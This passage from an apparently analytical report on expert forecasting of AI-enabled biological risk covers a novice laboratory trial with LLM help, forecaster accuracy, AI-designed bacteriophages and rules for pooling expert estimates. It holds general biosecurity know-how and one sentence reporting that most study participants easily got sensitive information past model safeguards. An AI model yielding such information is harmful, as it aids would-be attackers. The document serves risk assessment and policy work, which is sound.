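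An organiser can therefore use LLMs to try out questions before experts see them, and to update a forecast when new evidence arrives. The case for giving them a vote on biological guardrails is weaker. Neither study tested them on biology, and attack rates are the kind of open-ended quantity on which they differed most from people. Lorenz and Fritz also distinguish this work from ordinary forecasting, where predictions can eventually be checked against events. Skill at forecasting elections or prices does not show that an AI system can estimate the risk of an attack under imagined conditions.

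The models in these comparisons date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, says simulated experts could replace or supplement human ones. It recommends putting the simulated experts through a structured process such as Delphi, as one would with people.

### Can anyone judge a risk this small?

The main objection to all these numbers is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that informed people still can't agree on how much to worry because no AI-enabled biological attack on the scale they fear has happened.

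Past forecasts support the objection. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 169 forecasters and, because of information hazards, asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams and the institute report that biorisk experts gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction from such a pathogen, a hundred times the superforecasters' median of 0.01%.

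Waiting to see who is right doesn't help much either. If the annual risk is 0.03%, the chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 99.7%. At 0.3% it is 97%, and at 1.5% it is 86%. Ten years without one would therefore barely help in choosing between the first two figures, and would be only weak evidence against the third.

The usual reply is that governments have to make such judgements anyway. In choosing whether to require screening, a government decides whether the benefit is worth the cost, even if nobody writes down a probability. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts for this reason, and describes them as probably the best available, though they may be wrong. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the institute, told TIME that near-term AI could "meaningfully increase" the risk, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the exact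 figures.

This reply shows that some judgement is unavoidable, but a forecast of 0.3% may still be inaccurate. An organiser can check whether a decision would change if the forecast were badly wrong. Suppose AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the guardrails in the 2025 study cut the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. That would save at least 850 lives a year on average. At $8.75 million a life, the US government value that Righetti uses, the benefit would be about $7.4 billion a year.

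The benefit falls to about $740 million if the experts overestimated the effect tenfold, and rises to about $74 billion if they underestimated it tenfold. A package costing $100 million a year would be worth having in all three cases, so a government could adopt it without settling the argument about the forecast. A package costing $20 billion would be worth having only in the last case, so that decision depends on how far the experts' numbers can be trusted.

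In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five sectors they looked at, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of risk with fixed safety requirements. A government could likewise require basic screening of every DNA order and use forecasts mainly to decide on the more expensive measures.

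## Testing expert judgement against results

A year without an epidemic barely helps show whether the right forecast was 0.03% or 0.3%. An organiser can still test a panel by also asking it to predict something nearer, such as the result of an experiment that will finish within months. If the experts do badly on that, readers have a reason to trust their other forecasts less.

A question that tests experts' judgement must have an answer they don't know beforehand, and the answer must be clear enough that nobody can argue about it afterwards. The question must also be relevant to the disaster the guardrails are meant to prevent, which is harder to arrange. An expert might predict a laboratory experiment well but know nothing about who would attempt an attack.

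### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site ran an experiment whose results could be used to test expert judgement. Earlier laboratory studies of whether AI helps novices had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

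All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before being randomly assigned to groups. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, with no teacher and no written protocols. The five tasks used low-risk materials but represented the steps of making a virus. Three were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

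Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
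| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order of the groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate one-quarter as high with LLMs to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, a difference that two groups of 75 would have been enough to detect. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

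After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that LLMs raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The LLM group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it can't rule out a modest one. Even the top of the range is far below the elevenfold rise in the number of capable people in Righetti's risk model, though he was estimating something broader than success in an eight-week trial. Righetti is also a senior author of the trial.

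### What 77 forecasters expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, during the trial. Before the results were in, the institute asked the 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in its later survey what share of each trial group would complete all three core tasks. Parry and colleagues published the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
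|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how many people would succeed with LLMs, by more than chance would explain. With 77 participants, the observed 5.2% is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% was too high.

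The evidence that superforecasters did better than the experts is much weaker. Parry and colleagues tested the differences using p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. Comparing the virologists with everyone else gave p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts about the LLM group and 0.179 for those about the internet group. Comparing superforecasters with both kinds of expert gave 0.239 and 0.727. The superforecasters still had the lowest medians, and the virologists the highest, in over 75% of the random resamples that the institute drew from the answers. The ranking is therefore plausible, but the evidence is too weak to justify leaving virologists off a panel.

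The ranking also depends on what the organiser scores. The virologists were furthest from both success rates, but their medians imply that LLMs would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues' statistical model also gave a best estimate of about a one-third increase, though with a wide margin of error. So the virologists may have been closer on the effect of AI, which matters most to a panel on guardrails. Their larger mistake was to overestimate what novices can do without AI, perhaps because the beginners they see mostly have a supervisor.

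Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the 15 most accurate people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. But the 12 questions were not independent tests, because they all concerned one experiment. Anyone who expected most novices to fail the tasks would have done well on nearly all the questions.

The most accurate forecasters didn't agree about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 either. Their median forecast was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. A quarter of these forecasters said 0.01% or less and a quarter said 0.725% or more, a gap of more than seventyfold. A minister who knew which forecasters understood the laboratory work best would still not have known which of these forecasts to believe.

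### The opposite mistake

In the institute's earlier survey, most participants expected AI to match a top team at troubleshooting virology experiments only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute had asked about the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The test has 322 questions, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Each describes an experiment, often with a picture, and the test-taker has to say what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search.

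The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that AI had probably also reached a second level the institute had asked about, this one on long written questions about biological threats.

The two surveys had different panels, so the people who underestimated progress on the test were not necessarily those who overestimated help in the laboratory. Together, the results suggest that experts expected AI to become good at virology questions slowly, and to be very useful to beginners once it had. AI became good at the questions quickly but was not much use to beginners that summer.

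The LLM group in the Active Site trial could use o3, the model that had matched the top team on the test. The trial therefore tested almost directly whether a model that scores that well can turn novices into competent laboratory workers, and in mid-2025 o3 could not. This is a reason to doubt the fivefold rise in risk that the experts forecast, at least if they were thinking mainly of novices. The trial did not test how much o3 helps trained biologists.

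Two opposite mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose an expert thinks the annual risk is 0.3% if AI fails the test and 0.9% if it passes, and gives AI a 10% chance of passing by 2028. The expert's overall forecast for 2028 is then 0.36%. Now suppose that AI is in fact certain to pass, but that passing raises the risk by only a fifth, from 0.3% to 0.36%. The overall forecast is correct, even though the expert greatly underestimated the chance of passing and greatly overestimated its effect on the risk.

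This expert would serve a regulator who needs only the total well, but would mislead one who wants a safeguard to take effect when AI passes the test. That regulator would think there were years to prepare and would expect far too much danger once AI passed. An organiser can find such mistakes by scoring the two parts separately.

### Why good test scores did not help much in the laboratory

Novices using models from the same period improved much more on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for some of them. Ten people had no science background and alternated between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and each worked under one of the two conditions.

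The novices with LLMs were 4.2 times as accurate as those without them, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts could not use LLMs and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A panel's forecast may therefore be wrong if it assumes that such safeguards work.

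The usual explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up by doing a task and can't easily learn from text. The Active Site trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single LLM, and people who used LLMs more heavily did no better at growing cells.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, identified another cause from the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable way to join them, which they could do on a computer. The trial's researchers had counted 56 people in the LLM group as requesting the correct materials. But many had requested a mix of correct and incorrect pieces, then used the incorrect ones.

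By the new count, only 29 people made their last attempt with a combination that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded at the hands-on part, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 people are counted as ready to start. The 41% may be too high for everyone else, since people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways. Even so, some failures that looked like clumsiness at the bench resulted from bad advice from the models.

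Developers can fix a model's bad advice more easily than a novice's lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a trial with newer models could find a larger benefit, but in November 2026 they still described such a trial as a future study. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), also from SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

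Newer tests give mixed evidence about how the next trial will turn out. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 149 changes that working scientists had made to published laboratory protocols and asked nine models to make suitable changes themselves. The best model, Claude Opus 5, earned 59% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34% and 47%. These are ordinary planning tasks for a laboratory scientist, so the models still have considerable room to improve even at the stage before lab work begins.

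*ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A novice's lack of manual skill matters less when a robot can do the handling. Participants in the Active Site trial worked by hand, so its results can't show how much AI would help someone with access to such a robot.

### The AI-designed viruses of August 2026

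Later results can also test a committee's written conclusions. In August 2026 a team at Stanford reported in *Science* that AI had designed complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes this as the first time anyone had used such AI to create an organism not seen in nature. The National Academies committee had concluded in March 2025 that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, so its report can look simply wrong.

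Pappas writes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the AI-designed viruses endanger only the bacterium *E. coli* and are over 90% similar to known viruses. The model had not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports in *AI设计出了新病毒，世界离“生化危机”还有多远？* (2026) that the researchers used one well-known virus as a template, tested 302 of the AI's designs and got 16 that worked.

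The result affects the committee's statements differently.

| Committee's statement in March 2025 | Position after the Stanford result |
|---|---|
| AI can't model disease and transmission well enough to design a virus with epidemic potential | Not contradicted, because the new viruses infect only bacteria |
| No available tool can design a new virus from scratch | Out of date if "from scratch" includes working from a template; otherwise it still stands |
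| The committee knows of no dataset that could train such a tool | Out of date, on the same reading, for simple viruses of bacteria; not tested for viruses that infect people |
| Someone still has to make the design and test it in a laboratory | Supported: 286 of the 302 designs failed |

In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) takes the stricter view of "from scratch", arguing that the model had in effect learned one famous virus and its close relatives and then produced variations on that virus. On this view even the committee's broadest claim still holds, but on the looser view it was out of date within six months, because the team posted a first version of the paper in September 2025. Neither view shows that the committee misjudged the tools it examined, because it was describing what was available when it wrote.

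The committee could have avoided much of this argument by saying what result would prove its claim wrong. A statement such as "no AI tool has designed a working virus less than 90% similar to any known one" is narrower than "from scratch", but anyone can check it later. Officials would also have known what to watch for. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers don't have a good sense of how quickly early signs of this ability would turn into full ability, but a committee can name the milestones without forecasting the speed.

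### Did the forecasters learn or conform?

The forecasts in the institute's follow-up survey were much closer together. The trial result, other respondents' predictions or both could have caused this. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Some of this change looks like learning. The forecasters had expected LLMs to help more than they did, and most of those who changed their minds became less worried. They also cut their estimates of whether novices could make a virus by much more than their estimates of an outbreak, which is sensible because the experiment tested laboratory skill, only one of the things an attacker needs. If the forecasters had only been copying one another, their estimates would have moved closer together, but the median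 would probably have shifted little.

The nine who raised their forecasts are harder to explain, because learning that AI had helped novices less than expected gave them little reason to worry more. Some may have moved up because everyone else was higher, which the institute could test by checking whether the nine had started well below the median. They may also have been responding to improvements in AI in the meantime. The institute could also check whether the 12 people who dropped out had held unusually high or low views.

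Experts can have good reason to move towards the group. A virologist who learns that 30 good forecasters expect a much lower number has learned something useful. But agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement in the first survey would have been.

The forecasts for a repeat of the trial show that a narrow spread can mislead. In the second survey, the median forecast for the LLM group was 7% for a 2026 repeat with newer models, and only 11% for 2030. Half the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, one extra success changes the result by 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone could easily push it outside that range. The forecasters may all have taken the only result they had, 5.2%, and added a little for progress. If so, they agreed closely because they shared one piece of evidence, and they could all be wrong if newer models have stopped giving the bad advice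 that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

An organiser who wants to separate learning from conformity can show the experts the trial result first, record their new answers and only then reveal what the others said. The organiser can then see whether the spread of answers narrowed in response to the evidence or only after the experts saw each other's answers. This adds one round of questions, which is very little work compared with the trial. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. The co-author found it very useful to have predictions on record beforehand. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the co-author would like to see similar trials about every six months.

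## Weighting and combining the answers

Every panel report weights its experts, even if nobody chose the weights. People who weren't invited have a weight of zero, and if one panel member writes the summary, that person usually has the most influence. An organiser can replace some of these hidden weights with an explicit aggregation rule, a formula that combines many answers into one. The choice of formula can change an estimate of risk sevenfold.

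### Hidden weights

Organisers set the first weights when they decide whom to invite. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, counting everyone equally gave the 17 virologists 22% of the weight, and the 30 superforecasters and 30 biosecurity experts 39% each. The virologists made the highest forecasts of novices' success, so the panel's overall medians would probably have been higher if it had included 30 virologists.

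In a meeting, influence also depends on who speaks most and how persuasive they are. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, call this "self-weighting" and warn that dominant or prestigious members can gain too much influence. A Delphi process avoids this by keeping answers anonymous and counting each one once. Hanea and colleagues also analysed a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, in which their 150 participants discussed questions online. People who posted more comments and sources made more accurate forecasts, so active members may deserve some extra influence. But people who seemed more confident, because they gave narrower ranges, were not significantly more accurate, so a chair has little reason to expect a better answer from deferring to the most confident person.

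The report's drafters then decide which points to include and how strongly to word them. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) notes that Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on contributions from 100 experts. Sometimes the drafters also supply the numbers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the four authors chose illustrative success rates and attack volumes for their cyberattack model themselves, so quoting those numbers as the field's view would give four people all the weight. They wrote that a mature version would use estimates elicited from experts.

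Veto power is the strongest form of hidden weighting. If a twelve-member committee can publish only what no member objects to, one member can remove a sentence that the other eleven support.

### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted epidemic will kill 100,000 people next year. They say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
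|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 2.3% |
| Median | The middle answer, in order of size | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p) | 0.32% |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The five answers are odds of about 1 to 9,999, 1 to 999, 1 to 332, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds and taking the fifth root gives about 1 to 312, or a probability of 0.32%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is why specialists call it logarithmic pooling.

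The calculation uses odds because geometric means of probabilities can be inconsistent. If one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event won't happen is also about 10%, but the two figures should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50% for both.

The rules also react differently when one expert changes an answer.

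| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.32% |
| 10% becomes 20% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.01% becomes zero | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0 |

The most worried expert's answer accounts for 88% of the mean, while the least worried expert's answer has almost no effect on it. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both very high and very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero. An organiser who uses it should therefore ask experts for their smallest plausible value instead of zero, so that one careless answer doesn't override all the others.

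### When each rule is defensible

According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026), the right rule depends on why the experts differ. The paper shows that a mean is correct when the answers describe alternative situations, only one of which applies. For example, the expert who said 10% might believe that a capable group is already planning an attack, while the others believe that no such group exists. If a minister thinks each of the five experts has a one-in-five chance of being right about the situation, the overall risk is the mean, 2.3%.

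The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the experts have seen much the same evidence but disagree about how strong it is. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as an average of the experts' evidence. Later updates are also easy because, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) points out, updating every expert's forecast before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled forecast. The same paper cites studies in which this rule performed very well on real data.

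The median is the safest choice when some answers may be mistakes or deliberate exaggerations, because someone who misreads the question or says 90% to get attention can barely move it.

All three rules give the wrong answer if the experts have separate evidence that points the same way. Suppose two experts both start from a risk of 0.1%, and each then learns something different that triples the odds. Each now estimates 0.3%, and all three rules would give a combined estimate of 0.3%, but someone who knew both facts would estimate about 0.9%. If both experts had merely read the same report, 0.3% would be correct.

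Forecasting tournaments sometimes push the pooled answer further from 50% to account for forecasters having separate evidence, which has improved scores in several studies that Tammet and colleagues cite. Panels on rare disasters should be very careful with this adjustment because it treats 50% as the natural starting point, and no one would start from a 50% chance of an epidemic next year. Multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by 1.5, for example, would cut the five experts' estimate from 0.32% to 0.018%.

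### What the median leaves out

The median would still be 0.3% if the most worried expert had said 90% instead of 10%. A policymaker who fears the worst case can't learn from the median how high the most worried experts put the risk.

The choice between the median and the mean can change a decision. Suppose a guardrail would halve the risk of this epidemic. It would save an average of 150 lives a year if the risk is 0.3% (the median), and about 1,140 if it is 2.3% (the mean). At the $8.75 million per life used earlier, those benefits are worth about $1.3 billion and $10 billion a year. A guardrail that costs $5 billion a year is therefore worth having under the mean but not under the median.

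Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that, in studies of AI misuse, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This is a good reason to look at the high answers, but it doesn't justify automatically preferring the mean. The $5 billion decision depends almost entirely on one person, who may know something important or may have misunderstood the question. Asking that person to explain the 10% would help more than arguing about formulas. A cautious government can also give missed dangers more weight when it makes the decision, without changing the estimate of how likely they are.

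Real surveys can have the same problem. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.3%, and a quarter of the answers were 1% or higher. If those top answers were all exactly 1%, the mean could be as low as about 0.33%. If they averaged 10%, the mean would be at least 2.6%. The published quartiles don't show which figure is closer to the actual mean.

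### Cooke's classical model

Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who do better on test questions. The best-known version is the classical model developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formulas.

The analyst first finds questions from the experts' field that the experts don't know the answers to. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall below the low value, 9 on each side of the middle value within the low-to-high range, and 1 above the high value.

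The analyst measures how far the actual counts are from this pattern:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fall in band k, and pₖ is the share that should fall there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It ranges from 1, when the shares match exactly, to nearly 0.

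Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The weight is then:

weight ∝ calibration × informativeness, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. The panel's answer is the weighted arithmetic mean.

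Here are invented test results for the same five experts, with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert's risk forecast | True answers in each band | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.3% | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10% | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 0.0009 | 2.0 | 0 |

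The weighted risk is 0.29%. The expert who said 0.01% gave the narrowest ranges but gets no credit for them, because half the true answers fell outside. If the experts who said 0.3% and 10% had swapped test results, the weighted risk would be 5.1%, so the result of this method can depend heavily on who passes the test.

### Do performance weights work?

In the earliest large comparison, performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result. The researchers scored both methods on the same questions, and with the same formula, that they had used to set the weights.

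In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions. Cooke (2008) replied with a different test in *Response to discussants*. Two larger analyses followed, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) and *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

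| Analysis | How it tested the weights | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | Leave out one question at a time and predict it | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Set weights on half the questions, test on the other half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Colson and Cooke | Set weights on 80% of the questions, test on the rest | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | The same, with more studies | 42 of 49 studies |

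Colson and Cooke explain why leaving out one question biases Clemen's test against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight and the panel correctly says 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who said 80% gets four times the weight of the other, and the panel says 68%. The analyst then scores that 68% forecast against the missing tail. Even so, 42 wins out of 49 is far more than chance would produce.

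On new questions, the performance-weighted panels scored better overall than the equally weighted ones because their ranges were narrower, but their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54. Colson and Cooke consider a calibration gap of about this size small, since individual experts' scores often differ by factors of thousands. But a policymaker worried about rare disasters may not want narrower ranges that are slightly less reliable.

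Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' middle values gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. The ratio of these figures implies that equal weighting gave errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full ranges, which any organiser can do without testing them first.

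Critics also doubt that the weights measure anything lasting. According to Hanea and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that stable differences between experts are too difficult to measure. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, pointed to the extensive public data on experts' performance. Later evidence mostly supports Cooke on this point, showing that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 real panels, average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels.

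It is hard to identify the best experts from a short test. One study of ice sheets tested 20 experts on 16 questions. When the analysts set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received weight from at least one group. Seven of those eight received all the weight from some groups and none from others. In a study labelled "San Diego", weights based on test performance won clearly on the original questions but lost on new ones, however many questions the analysts used to set the weights.

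Calleo's newer criticism is that the calibration formula assumes the test questions are independent, when several may share a cause, such as one unexpected economic shock. Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, the usual score wrongly rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%.

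A panel on biological AI would face this problem if it used the 12 related questions about the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues in effect tried a simple version of performance weighting when they analysed the 15 most accurate forecasters, the top fifth, separately. In the follow-up survey, that group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.10%, half the overall median. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary, though they also tried others.

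Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for these panels. They avoid the uncertainty of assigning weights, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes, but they count unreliable members as much as good ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which treats AI models as the experts, equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when noisy ones were added. An organiser with ten or more varied and relevant test questions can also calculate performance weights and see whether they change the decision.

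### Counting people or counting sectors

A panel that uses equal weights must still decide what to count. Suppose twelve experts estimate the share of the risk from design tools that managed access would remove, and all the experts within each sector give the same answer.

| Sector | Experts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity researchers | 8 | 60% |
| Design tool developers | 2 | 20% |
| DNA suppliers | 2 | 30% |

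Averaging by person gives an estimate that managed access would remove 48% of the risk. Averaging by sector lowers the estimate to 37%, because each DNA supplier then has four times the weight of each biosecurity researcher. If a government has decided to act only on measures that remove at least 40% of the risk, managed access qualifies only when the answers are averaged by person.

The result of counting by sector also depends on how the organiser defines the sectors. If the organiser groups the developers and suppliers together as "industry", their average is 25% and the average of the two sectors is 43%, so managed access passes again on the same answers.

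The argument for counting by person is that each of the eight researchers may have separate evidence. But if they all rely on the same few studies, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to eight, and counting by sector is fairer.

### Shared errors

Averaging improves a forecast because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that everyone makes remain. If virologists overestimate what beginners can do because they mostly see them working under supervision, asking more virologists will only repeat the error. Experts who have read the same reports can also share mistakes. So can experts with a common funder, since people who doubt that a risk is serious are less likely to seek or receive money to study it.

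Survey statisticians have a formula for this, known as Kish's design effect, which Calleo adapts for related test questions. Applied to experts, it gives the number of independent experts that a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r is 0 if the experts' errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make exactly the same error.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
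|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, a thousand experts provide no more information than two independent ones. Adding experts from a second field, with different training and sources, can therefore help more than adding another hundred from the first.

The formula also gives a compromise for the twelve experts. If errors within each sector have a correlation of 0.5 and errors in different sectors are unrelated, the eight researchers count as 1.8 people and each pair as 1.3. The weighted average is 39%, much closer to the result by sector than to the result by person. Nobody knows the correlation exactly, but an organiser can estimate it from past questions with known answers or try several plausible values.

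Weighting cannot correct an error that every group makes in the same direction. In the laboratory trial, the virologists predicted that 40% of novices with LLMs would succeed and the superforecasters predicted 16%, but only about 5% did. Any weighted average of the two forecasts lies between 16% and 40%, so no choice of weights could have produced 5%. An organiser would have to lower both forecasts to correct for a tendency to overestimate, and a single trial is weak evidence for such a correction.

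### Reporting the result

The most useful thing an organiser can publish is the full set of individual answers, with each person's sector but not their name. Readers can then combine the answers by their own rule and see whether a median of 0.3% reflects broad agreement or answers ranging from 0.01% to 10%. On a small panel, the sector alone may identify someone, so the organiser should agree with members in advance how much detail to publish.

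If experts give ranges, the organiser should publish those too and take care when combining them. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends of ranges a common and "rather severe mistake". If one expert says 0 to 1 and another says 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which neither thinks plausible. Righetti pooled his reviewers' answers similarly, taking separate medians of their low, middle and high values. The resulting range shows roughly how uncertain a typical reviewer was, but not how much the reviewers disagreed.

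As with a consensus threshold, the organiser should write down the aggregation rule before seeing any answers. The rule should cover how to define the sectors and what to do with zeros, blanks and obvious misunderstandings. Otherwise someone can choose the mean to get a stricter policy or the median to get a looser one.

Finally, the report should show the main result under two rules that could give different answers, such as the median and the mean, or counting by person and by sector. For the five experts, it could give the median as 0.3% and the mean as 2.3%, and note that nearly all of the difference comes from one answer of 10%. A guardrail that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would be worth having under either rule. For one costing $5 billion, the government would know to find out why that expert said 10% before deciding.

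## Where sectors disagree and how reports handle it

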